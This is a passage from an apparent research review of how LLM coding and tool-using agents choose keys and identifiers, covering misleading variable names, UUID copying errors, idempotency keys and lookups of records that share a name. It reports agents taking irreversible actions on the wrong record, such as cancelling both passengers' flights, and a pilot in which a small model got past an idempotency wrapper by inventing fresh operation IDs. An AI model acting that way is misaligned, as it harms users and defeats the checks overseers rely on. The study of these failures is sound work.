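All five models avoided `recipient_id` almost completely, which is better explained by the lack of a usable ID than by readability bias. The requests contained an address, such as kevin@example.com, but no ID. Since `recipient_id` appears to need a value that the model doesn't have, a careful programmer would also choose `to`. The avoidance disappeared when Li and colleagues gave the fields of both tools identical descriptions, which suggests that the models were guessing what the field would accept rather than avoiding the letters "id". A request with both an address and an ID would test preference much better, but Li and colleagues did not try one.

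In their experiment with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the form of the request also mattered. One tool had separate fields for a project's owner and name, and the other combined them in a single field. The models generally preferred separate fields, but less strongly when the request gave owner and name as a single path. GPT-5.4 mini's odds of choosing separate fields fell from about 46:1 to about 7:1, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to favoring the single field. By the same logic, an agent asked to find "Maria Lopez's" payments may search by name, while one given her user ID may search by ID.

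### From tools to database keys

Most of these experiments deliberately made the options equally suitable, so only wording and position could affect the choice. An email address and a user ID usually aren't equally suitable, and the tenfold ratios would probably shrink, possibly by a lot, if one tool were visibly better. When the user asked for a copy and only one tool could make one, all five models chose that tool every time. Without that request, they had chosen the first tool in the list at least 81% of the time.

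When the tool that could send a copy also had the `recipient_id` field, three models called the other tool in a third to nearly half of the trials, and the copy was not sent. This is the closest these experiments come to showing an agent choose a less suitable tool because its field is more readable. The result is still ambiguous because either choice could have failed, since one tool could not send the copy and the other seemed to need an ID the model did not know.

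Models also make mistakes when one option is better and nothing misleads them. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five candidates. On harder requests, where the search system had included the right tool but not ranked it first, the figure was 60.9%. In a test of which keys models choose, such errors of skill would add wrong choices of both readable fields and opaque identifiers.

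Wording probably has more influence on the choice of a key than on the email task. A user who wants a copy says so in the request, but a user who wants payments matched to accounts rarely mentions that buyers may enter a different address, so the agent has to think of it. On the other hand, Li and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum, and allowed only a single step, whereas a coding agent can think at length, read the rest of the program and inspect the data. These differences have opposite effects, and the experiments don't show which is larger. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the MenuGen task twice, once as a user would normally write it and once with a sentence saying that the two addresses may differ. If the agent stops matching by email in the second version, it knew how to use the ID but had not noticed why it needed to.

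## Code agents that follow names rather than the program

Unlike a model choosing between tools, a coding agent can read the program to check whether a name is accurate. But when researchers gave models programs with misleading names, the models often followed the names instead of the code. This matters for choosing keys because a column's name is usually the first thing an agent learns about it. However, a model that trusts names doesn't necessarily prefer fields whose values a person can read.

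### Three versions of one function

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments, using a renaming method they call Face/Off. The meaning of a variable's name has no effect when a program runs, so if a programmer replaces every `mean` in a function with `var0`, the function returns the same results. Face/Off renames only what the snippet itself defines, because changing names defined elsewhere, such as Python's built-in `sum`, would break the link to the code they refer to.

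Here is one function from the experiment with three sets of names:

```python
# Original names
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
    return sum(abs(x - mean) for x in numbers) / len(numbers)

# Anonymous names
def func0(para0):
    var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)
    return sum(abs(x - var0) for x in para0) / len(para0)

# Misleading names
def even_odd_count(num):
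    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
    return sum(abs(x - even_count) for x in num) / len(num)
```

The function computes the average distance of numbers from their mean. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the mean is 2.5 and the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so all three versions return 1. The misleading names come from an unrelated function that counts even and odd numbers. Shen and colleagues also tested a milder change, replacing each name with one of similar meaning.

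OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of each version, through the line that computes the average, and had to write the rest. It completed the original and anonymous versions correctly. For the misleading version, it wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference, which is 0 for the same list. That code overwrites `even_count`, which the line above had set to the average.

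### Four tasks

The table gives one model's results on function completion and three other tasks. In the matching task, a model decided whether a snippet matched a description. In the search task, it ranked snippets by how well they fitted a description, and would score 100 if the right snippet always came first and 50 if it always came second. The summary score measures how many words a one-sentence summary shares with the function's documentation, and the completion score is the percentage of functions that passed their tests.

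| Task | Model | Original names | Similar names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search | text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summary | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Every model scored lowest on every task when the names were misleading. In the matching task, the models made most of their extra mistakes by rejecting the correct description. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted it for 57% of the snippets with original names but only 15% of those with misleading names.

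These drops alone don't show that the models relied too much on names. A good name conveys the programmer's intent, so removing it removes useful information. A person would also write a worse summary of a function if it were called `func0`. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* that models solved up to 30 percentage points fewer tasks when descriptive variable names were removed from the example programs in their prompts.

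The completion results are evidence against a general aversion to opaque names. All four models that Shen and colleagues tested on completion did better with placeholders such as `var0` than with readable names similar in meaning to the originals, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names.

### Choosing between two descriptions

Shen and colleagues changed the matching task to separate the effect of losing a helpful name from the effect of seeing a wrong one. The model now saw one snippet and two descriptions. One was correct, and the other described the program that had supplied the misleading names. The table shows how often each model chose the correct description.

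| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Three of the four models did almost exactly as well with anonymous names as with the original ones, so the rest of the code contained enough information to choose the right description. With misleading names, the same three models chose the wrong description for 21% to 27% of the snippets, even though that information was still there. The misleading names, rather than a lack of information, led them to choose the description of a program that shared only those names with the snippet.

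GPT-3.5-turbo probably scored 52.39% by following the names for some snippets and the code for others, rather than by guessing, which would give about the same score. If it had always followed the names, it would have scored close to zero. The summaries were similarly mixed. Under misleading names, they resembled the correct description most, but they resembled the other program's description more than a random one.

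The anonymization was also incomplete, because the snippets kept the names of outside functions. When Shen and colleagues hid most of those names, accuracy on the original matching task fell further. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 79.3% to 75.5%, after adjusting for the extra lines of code this added.

### A task in which the names hardly mattered

Shen and colleagues also asked the model to give a variable's type, such as whole number, text or list. They selected 317 variables whose type can be determined from nearby lines of code alone. For example, a variable that starts as an empty list and then gains items must be a list, whatever its name.

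The effect of the names nearly disappeared. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% with the original names, 79.5% with anonymous ones and 84.9% with misleading ones. Across the three models tested, accuracy differed from the original-name score by at most 3.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Models therefore use the evidence, rather than just following names, when it is close by and easy to read. However, the comparison with the other tasks is not quite fair, because here the researchers renamed one variable in each snippet and left every other name in place. Some of the difference may come from this smaller change, and some from the ease of the task.

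### Two attempts at a remedy

If the models follow wrong names because they don't realize that names can be wrong, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues gave the models examples of misleadingly named code with correct summaries, told them to replace all names with placeholders before answering, or did both. Several scores for misleading names improved, and the scores for original names hardly changed, but none of the prompts closed the gap between the two.

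They also trained smaller models further on code with anonymous names. These are the summary scores for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B:

| Training data | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Anonymous code | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Half of each | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on anonymous code made the model more robust to misleading names but somewhat lowered its score on normal code. Training on the mixed data preserved more of that score but gave much less protection. Because training changed how much the model relied on names, at least part of that reliance is learned. This fits the habit explanation better than a fixed inability to read code.

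All these models are old. The large ones date from 2024, and CodeBERT, one of the smaller ones, dates from 2020. None worked as an agent that could run the code and see that the output was wrong.

### Newer models

Larger models show a different weakness. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) renamed everything in a program in one of several ways, such as using placeholders, misleading names or strings that look almost alike. They then asked four models to predict the program's output. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for selected results. ClassEval and LiveCodeBench are collections of test programs.

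| Model and programs | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, ClassEval | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, ClassEval | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 75.5 |

Misleading names often did less harm than placeholders, and look-alike strings were usually the worst. To predict an output, a model has to follow each variable from line to line, which is harder when the names are easy to confuse. This is a limit of skill rather than a preference, and a model could have the same trouble keeping several UUIDs apart.

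The same experiment showed a sign of memorization. When the researchers gave the LiveCodeBench programs new inputs, Llama 4 Maverick sometimes answered with the output for the old input. It did so for nine programs with original names, but only five with look-alike strings and three with misleading names. Familiar names seem to help a model recall a program it has seen instead of working out the answer.

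Small reasoning models behaved more like those in Face/Off. In Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 predicted 63.8% of outputs correctly with original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading ones. The accuracy of 50 computer science students who worked through the same programs in an earlier experiment barely changed, at 40%, 39% and 38%. The most experienced students did best with misleading names, though that group was small.

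Agents that repair real software also depend on familiar names. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 reported problems in well-known public projects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, consistently replaced the projects' own names with other plausible ones, such as `LedgerSuite` for `QuerySet`. GPT-5.1 then solved 37.2% of the problems instead of 44.6%, and took 63% more steps. The solve rates of two other models fell by 6.0 and 6.4 percentage points.

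Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 problems that arose after its release, which it could not have memorized. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, which included reordering and rewriting some of the code as well as renaming. This suggests that the agents had lost their familiarity with well-known projects, not their ability to understand renamed code. But 19 solved problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

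### Claude Opus 4.6 and the wrong names it kept

A model may also keep a name that it appears to have identified as wrong. Website owners often scramble, or "obfuscate", their JavaScript to make it hard to copy, but the scrambled program can still contain its old names in an encoded list. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) put wrong names into such a list and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore the code. The program moved points around a screen. The force that pushed the points apart was named `attraction` instead of `repulsion`, and the setting that slowed them down was named `amplification` instead of `damping`.

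Claude kept both wrong names in all 12 runs of a test with four prompts. One prompt told it to verify that each name matched the mathematics, and another warned that somebody might have planted false names. Yet in 15 of 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo checked by hand, the answer that kept the wrong name also described the operation correctly, sometimes in a comment beside that name.

Changing the task helped much more than asking for care:

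| Request | Runs with `attraction` | Runs with `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A second program, which finds the shortest path on a map, gave similar results. Claude kept wrong names in all five runs where it restored the code and in none of the five where it wrote the program from scratch.

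Claude also kept `combustion` as a name for the repelling force in all five runs, even though the word doesn't sound right for it. But when every name on the list came from engineering, Claude identified the mismatch and corrected them all.

Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that Claude treats restoring code as translation, with the recovered names as part of the original text. If so, keeping the names even when they are wrong is defensible, since a person restoring a damaged document would also hesitate to correct its author. When the code was already readable, Claude corrected the wrong names in every test. The study covers only two programs, its main runs gave the model no tools, and one person designed the tests and scored the comments. Claude relied on the names it was given, but it had no reason to weigh readable names against opaque ones.

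### A prefix that led agents to add passwords

Names can also influence what an agent builds. In another experiment, coding agents built a document management service and then extended it twice. A fresh agent carried out each step and saw only the task and the existing code. The experimenters varied the prefix on the names of the first four functions, using `secure_`, `safe_`, `unsafe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_` or a control, with three runs for each. No task mentioned logins, but in all three `secure_` runs the agents added password fields and hashed the passwords. They did so in none of the other 15 runs.

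Suppose the prefix had no effect and three of the 18 runs would have included passwords anyway. The number of ways to pick three runs out of 18 is

(18 × 17 × 16) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 816

and only one of these consists of the three `secure_` runs. The chance of this split is therefore 1 in 816, or about 0.12%. But a perfect split for any of the six conditions would have looked just as striking, which makes the chance 6 in 816, or 1 in 136. Anyone who compares many features of the code will also find some that match a prefix by luck. Passwords are an obvious thing to expect from the word "secure", though, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

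Three runs give little information about the size of the effect. An agent that added passwords half the time would still add them in all three runs one time in eight.

This behavior is reasonable, because existing code is often the only guide to what a project's owner wants. A programmer who joins a project full of functions called `secure_create_user` might also conclude that the owner cares about security. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly agents follow existing code. It tested four recent agents on six choices where either option would work, such as returning a task's ID as the number 1 or as the text "1". With no examples to copy, all four agents made the same choices. When all the existing files did the opposite and the agents were asked to follow the project's conventions, they switched in 359 of 360 trials.

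Files that handled the same kind of record had by far the most influence. Agents adopted the other option in 96% of trials when only those three files used it, but in 4% when only three files for a different kind of record did. An agent that adds a refund page to a shop will therefore probably identify customers the way the existing payment pages do, by email address or by user ID. If an agent matches customers by email in a project that already has code, it may be following that code rather than the model's own tendency.

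Coding agents respond to a name's meaning as well as its unfamiliarity. In *NameTrap* (2026), six coding agents wrote insecure code in 31.1% of trials when names were chosen to suggest it, 11.8% when names were random, and 6.6% when names were neutral.

### Longer names on GitHub

If models rely on descriptive names, they may also write more of them. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared GitHub projects created in September 2025. A project went in the first group if at least one of its commit messages contained the word ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek.

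In all six programming languages studied, the projects in this group had longer names on average. Python function names averaged 15.99 characters and 2.75 words, compared with 13.69 characters and 2.45 words in the other projects. The names also followed each language's usual style more closely, such as `user_name` in Python and `userName` in Java. That looks more like adherence to convention than a separate preference for readable names.

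The comparison can't show that models caused the difference. A message that mentions Claude may be about a chatbot feature in the product, and many people use a model without mentioning it. If models do lengthen names, model-written code in the second group would make the difference look smaller than it is. The projects may also differ in other ways, since people who document their tools may also choose names more carefully. Tamura and Tsugawa collected the code in September 2026, about a year after the projects began, so the names may not come from the changes that mentioned a model.

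Even if the effect were proven, it would provide little evidence about how agents choose keys. A descriptive variable name takes almost no effort and, unlike the choice of a key, doesn't change what the program does.

### From variable names to data fields

Nearly all of these experiments varied the names of data fields, but readability bias concerns their values. A column of random strings can have a readable name, such as `user_id`. An agent that trusts names has no reason to choose `email` over `user_id`, and may well choose `user_id` because it sounds more like a key. Trust in names could therefore work against readability bias when column names are accurate.

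Inaccurate names can make the same trust look like a bias. Suppose a payment company sends the shop a file with these columns:

| Column | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `customer_id` | The payment company's own number for the payer |
| `ref_7` | The shop's user ID |
| `email` | The address entered at checkout |

An agent that relies on field names will probably try `customer_id` first and find that nothing matches. If it then overlooks `ref_7`, it will fall back on the email address. A preference for readable values would produce the same code, but if the agent is relying on names, renaming `ref_7` to `shop_user_id` should be enough to change it. If the agent then still matches by email, trust in names is not the cause.

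An agent could also avoid the error by looking at a few rows and seeing that the values in `ref_7` have the same form as the shop's user IDs. The type experiment gives some reason to expect that a model will use such readily available evidence. The weakness of the email address is harder to spot this way, because most rows will match.

The experiments give some indirect support to the habit explanation. Models use familiar names to recall familiar programs, so a column called `email` in both tables may lead an agent to write the join it has seen most often. Besides scrambling the column's values, an experimenter could test this by keeping the values and giving the column an unfamiliar name. The new name should make an agent that follows names less likely to join on the column, but it shouldn't affect one that prefers readable values and has looked at the data.

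## How well agents handle opaque identifiers

An agent that copies random strings badly has good reason to avoid them when it has to write them itself, as in a tool call. Older and smaller models make mistakes with UUIDs. The best models of 2026 copy a random string almost perfectly, and most of the remaining errors come from long lists.

### From one UUID to 24 tokens

Models' vocabularies have single tokens for common words but not for random strings, so the tokenizer cuts a UUID into fragments of a few characters. The group f81d4fae, for example, might become f, 81, d, 4 and fae. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, a post for the software company Boundary, Hale counted 24 tokens for one UUID in OpenAI's tokenizer. Ordinary English takes about 1.25 tokens per word, and a three-digit number takes one.

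The model can go wrong at each token. If the chance of an error is ε per token and errors are independent, the chance of copying T tokens perfectly is

(1 − ε)^T

With one error per 1,000 tokens, a UUID comes out right with a probability of 0.999^24, or 0.976, so about 2.4% of UUIDs are wrong. Longer answers fare much worse at the same rate:

| What the model has to copy | Tokens | Chance of at least one error |
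|---|---|---|
| One UUID | 24 | 2.4% |
| 10 UUIDs | 240 | 21% |
| 100 UUIDs | 2,400 | 91% |
| 100 numbers of up to three digits | 100 | 9.5% |

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but even at that rate the email address may be the worse choice. In the invented MenuGen example, matching by email fails for 10% of buyers, about four times as many as matching by UUID. A miscopied UUID is also easier to notice than a wrong match like Ruth's, because the agent usually gets an error or an empty result and can try again.

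### How often models miscopy random strings

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models lists of long decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code containing every number exactly. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs were perfect. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs were.

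Small independent errors can't explain that drop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best of the 11 models, made no errors in its runs with 100 numbers, which totaled roughly 20,000 numbers. Even if its true error rate were one in 5,000, it should have copied a list of 300 perfectly about 94% of the time. It never did, and on average its code contained 74% of the numbers. It probably stopped early or lost its place. Haque and colleagues suspect a limit on output length but can't confirm it because they didn't record the lengths. Across all the models, 45% of the runs with 300 numbers contained none of them. These are failures at producing long, monotonous output, which an agent doesn't have to do when it enters one customer ID in a tool call.

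Newer models copy single strings very well unless the strings are repetitive. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to repeat strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 strings of each length and kind. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on strings with long runs of the same letter, either writing far too many letters or stopping too soon. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 112 of the 500 repetitive strings but never did so for a random string.

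The likely reason is that a model copies by finding the last few characters it wrote in the original string, then writing whatever comes next there. A short sequence rarely occurs twice in a random string, so the randomness that makes a UUID hard for a person to copy helps the model keep its place.

If a model copied nine out of ten of the 3,000-letter strings perfectly, it would make about one error per 28,000 characters. At that rate, it would get a 36-character UUID wrong about once in 800 copies, so difficulty with copying would be a poor reason for a current model to look up a customer by email address rather than by ID.

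Guo and colleagues tested one string at a time, but agents also have to pick the right ID from many similar ones before copying it. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists the kinds of identifier in the public documentation of tools that agents use. These include random UUIDs, ticket numbers that count upward, and IDs that contain their creation time. IDs created at nearly the same time can begin with the same characters, so a model that finds its place by matching characters could switch from one ID to another while copying. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test it.

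### Boundary's test with integers

Hale tested how Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, handles many IDs at once. The model received a list of 200 items, each labeled with one of 100 class IDs, and had to list every class once, with the names and number of items in it. Hale chose this task because a program can check the answers, although an ordinary program could also do the task without a model.

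The class IDs were UUIDs in one version and integers in another. In a third, a program replaced the UUIDs with integers before the request and restored the UUIDs in the model's answer. The error count is the total of misspelled IDs, missing IDs and wrong item counts.

| Class IDs | Errors in run 1 | Errors in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 |
| Integers | 7 | 5 |
| UUIDs swapped for integers | 5 | 6 |

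Boundary ran this test twice, and the two UUID results differ by more than a factor of two. The company makes a toolkit for such tasks and was considering adding the swap as a feature, so it had an interest in the outcome. The gap also depended on the size of the task. With 100 items in 50 classes, Haiku made two to four errors in all three versions. Opus 4, a larger model, had 100% accuracy with integers and 80% with UUIDs.

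Misspelled UUIDs probably account for only part of the gap. In the larger test, Haiku averaged about 43 more errors with UUIDs than with integers. If these were all misspellings at a constant rate, the test with 50 classes should have produced about 20. It produced no more than four errors of any kind. More likely, the longer list made the model mix up which items belonged together. The class IDs of 200 items take about 4,800 tokens as UUIDs and 200 as integers. Hale gives only the totals, so the share of each kind of error is unknown.

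The most informative result about readability bias is that models did better with integers than with UUIDs. The number 37 contains no more information about a class than a UUID does, so lack of meaning can't explain the difference. Length and randomness explain it better, but the test can't separate their effects, which a short random code like the shop's `u-8Kq2` would help to do. The test also didn't include readable class names, so it provides no evidence that names work better than integers.

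If an agent looks up customers by email address even when a short customer number such as 4127 is available, difficulty with UUIDs doesn't explain that choice.

To make the swap, a program numbers the distinct UUIDs in the data, puts the numbers in the prompt instead, and translates the numbers in the model's answer back into UUIDs. With fewer than 1,000 distinct UUIDs, each number is a single token. But mistakes become harder to notice. If the model writes 37 instead of 73, the program turns it into a valid UUID that belongs to something else, whereas a misspelled UUID would have matched nothing.

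### Anthropic's advice to leave IDs out

Some tool makers deliberately keep opaque identifiers away from agents. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) advised developers to have their tools return fields like a name or file type instead of "low-level technical identifiers" such as UUIDs. Anthropic reported, without giving figures, that replacing UUIDs with meaningful language made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks because it made up fewer things. It also reported that even numbering the records from zero helped, which agrees with the Boundary result, since those numbers mean nothing either.

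Anthropic recognized that an agent sometimes needs the ID for its next step, for example when it finds Jane by name and then has to message user 12345. It therefore suggests letting the agent choose between two formats. In the post's example, which uses the chat service Slack, the "detailed" format returns a message thread with the thread, channel and user IDs in 206 tokens. The "concise" format leaves out the IDs and takes 72 tokens.

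If an agent asks for the concise format and then has to act on one of those users, it has only the user's name unless it makes another call. An observer who saw only the final action might think the agent preferred names, when it had no ID to use. The advice also covers only what a tool shows an agent, not what a database should store, so applying it carelessly can make readable output conflict with sound stored keys.

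Anthropic's current documentation recommends returning UUIDs, which the company's earlier guidance advised leaving out. *Define tools*, which covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, tells developers to return "semantic, stable identifiers (for example, slugs or UUIDs)" rather than opaque internal references. A slug is a short readable label often used in web addresses, such as `blue-wool-scarf`. The documentation doesn't explain the change, which may reflect models that copy IDs more accurately, or only a different author's view of which IDs are useful.

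### Station S4 and the invented "BOND-1"

An agent may make up an identifier that it hasn't been shown. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026), a study from Siemens, tested Qwen3-32B with 72 questions about simulated factories and a warehouse. The questions used everyday terms such as "the bonding station", while the tools expected a station ID such as S4. When the tools accepted any text, the model made up an identifier in 31 of the 72 calls, such as "BOND-1" for the bonding station and "TABLET-PRESS-1" for a machine that presses pills. When the tools listed the valid IDs, it made up none.

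The invented IDs that Chethan quotes are all readable because the model had never been given the real ID and could only build a guess from familiar words. Once S4 was on the list, the model used it without difficulty, even though S4 is nearly as opaque as a UUID. The experiment therefore shows a lack of information, not a preference for readable IDs, and supplying the information fixed the problem.

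The wrong guesses caused serious errors in the answers. In an earlier trial, the agent searched for BOND-1, found no records and reported that the bonding station had no defects, when it actually had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

### New identifiers for old operations

Agents also have to create identifiers and remember them. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a card and gets no answer, so it doesn't know whether the charge went through. It can retry safely only if it sends the same idempotency key, an identifier for that particular operation, with both requests. The service then returns the first result instead of charging the card again.

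In a small pilot, an agent often failed to do so. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, took 17 cases in which an agent's code had failed after some of its changes to simulated apps had taken effect, and had the model gpt-oss-20b continue from there. The model could make its changes through a wrapper that took an operation ID and blocked any operation it had already received.

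The wrapper did not measurably help. The agent did something harmful, such as ordering a product twice, in six of the 17 cases without the wrapper and in five with it. When the researchers also blocked every change that bypassed the wrapper, the agent did harm in seven. It tended to give a repeated operation a new ID, so the wrapper treated the operation as new. In a variant where the researchers had set the original IDs themselves, the wrapper flagged a repeat three times, and each time the agent got past it by making up another ID.

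The pilot used one small model and one prompt, and some of the harmful actions were not repeats, so an ID could not have prevented them. Stronger models do much better. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models on simulated services that lost or delayed requests. When every operation that changed something accepted a key, the agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, so the error from the pilot still occurs, but rarely.

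Neither experiment offered a readable alternative to the key, so neither can show whether agents prefer readable fields. The weaker agent lacked the skill to recognize that its rewritten code was repeating an earlier operation. An agent with the same weakness could create a second ID for an existing customer, making one customer appear as two.

An experiment with two keys comes closer to a choice. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, told three versions of GPT-5.6 that an operation had timed out and that repeating it with the original key was safe. The keys were called key-A and key-B, one of them the original and the other useless. The prompt described the useless key in different ways, and the models could also decline to retry. The versions called Sol and Terra used the right key in all 40 trials under every description. Luna, the third version, did not:

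| Description of the useless key | Luna used the right key | Luna used the useless key | Luna did not retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (key not shown) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The two keys were equally opaque and very short, so neither a difference in readability nor trouble copying them can explain Luna's mistakes. The words beside the key misled it, much as edited descriptions misled the models that chose between tools. All three versions ran without extended reasoning, which might have helped Luna.

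### Labels that only the agent understands

Agents often use opaque labels when they write to people, which is evidence against a general preference for readable ones. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight current models work on research and business projects for a scripted requester, who saw the agent's replies but not its notes or tool calls. Another model, in the requester's position, then checked whether each reply made sense. Its verdicts agreed with the majority of five human annotators 82% of the time.

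Of the 480 replies, 258 (54%) failed. Among the failed replies, 42.2% contained a label that the agent had coined during its work, such as `crn_hierbm25_L`, and 46.1% pointed to material that the requester had never seen. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 compared a result with "R07's stated failure mode". R07 was the code a search tool had returned for a paper. The agent had opened the paper, so it could presumably have given the title instead.

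This is evidence against a general preference for readable labels, though not against a narrower preference in choosing keys. R07 was opaque to the requester but not to the agent, which had just read the paper. The coined label is cryptic but not random, since BM25 is a well-known method of ranking search results. More than half of the coined labels had first appeared in the agent's own files, stored memory or tool calls. The agents seem to have used whatever name was already in their context, as Claude Code did with its users' email addresses.

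The habit of using coined labels also varies between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 30%, and none of its failed replies contained a coined label. Claude Opus 5 failed 82% of the time, and about two thirds of its failed replies contained one. In a follow-up test, telling the agents that the user had not seen their work lowered the overall failure rate only from 52% to 50%. A message that specified what the reply must contain, including a definition of every name new to the user, lowered it to 43%.

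## Agents that act on a name when two records share it

An agent can copy an opaque identifier correctly and still change the wrong record, because it often has to find the identifier by searching for a name that two records may share. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two passengers have that name. The agent searches, gets reservation FR-5113 and passes that ID to the cancellation tool. If that reservation belongs to the other Sophia Silva, the agent has canceled a stranger's flight.

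Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this request in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* to study what stops an agent before an irreversible step. The user supplied only a name, and the cancellation tool accepted only an ID, so the agents never chose between the two. The experiment measures how far agents trust a name as proof that they have found the right record. This trust is different from readability bias, although it can do the same damage.

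### Six versions of one search

The flight request is one of 16 task templates, which cover 14 domains. In each template, the agent has a small store of records, a search tool, a tool that opens a record by its ID, and one tool that takes an irreversible action. The system prompt states only the agent's role, such as travel assistant. Each agent ran each template five times under each condition, for 80 runs per condition. A run counted as acting if the agent used the action tool successfully. When two records match, nothing in the request favors either one, so the agent should ask the user before acting.

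The researchers varied what the search returned. They tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors and, in October 2026, the three latest Claude and GPT models available to them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agents acted.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
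| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, from a tool whose description mentions this limit | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the search count showed that two records shared the name, the earlier agents still acted in more than half of their runs. Listing both records stopped most of them. The three newest models never acted when the search counted or listed the duplicate, but they nearly always acted when nothing indicated a duplicate.

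The earlier agents varied widely around these averages. Six of them acted in more than half of their runs even with both records in view, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 98%. Mistral Large 3, by contrast, acted in only 8% of runs with a single match, because it usually asked an unnecessary question instead.

Listing both records also gave less protection when the user first asked for an action on a different, unique record, as in "Cancel the flight reservation for Daniel Okafor", and then made the ambiguous request. The agent acted on the ambiguous request in 65% of runs, up from 20%. In 87% of those runs it acted on both matching records, so in the flight example it would have canceled the reservations of both Sophia Silvas.

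### Knowing about a second record and opening it

Most of the agents that acted despite a count showing two matching records had interpreted the count correctly. When Zhao and colleagues asked in a separate test how many records matched the description, Qwen3 Coder Next answered two in 99% of its replies. In the main test, it still acted in 95% of the runs that included a count, and it never opened the second record, which it could have reached with one search call.

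The 36 earlier agents acted in 8% of the runs where they opened the second record and in 74% of the runs where they didn't. Cautious agents may both open the record more often and act less often, which would exaggerate the effect of opening it. But when the same agent ran the same template, it still acted less often in runs where it opened the record, by 48 percentage points on average.

More reasoning can lead an agent to check the second record. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At high effort, it opened the record in 95% of runs and acted in 3%, but still acted in 96% of runs with only one match. The failure therefore looks more like a lack of skill or diligence, which more reasoning largely corrects, than a fixed preference for names.

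Agents acted on duplicates more often when the request included a sentence such as "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", even though the count showed more than one. Among the 18 agents that acted reliably on a single match, the rate of acting on a counted duplicate rose from 65% to 78%. GLM-4.7 changed the most. Adding the sentence reduced how often it opened the second record from 79% of runs to 5%, and increased how often it acted from 9% to 95%.

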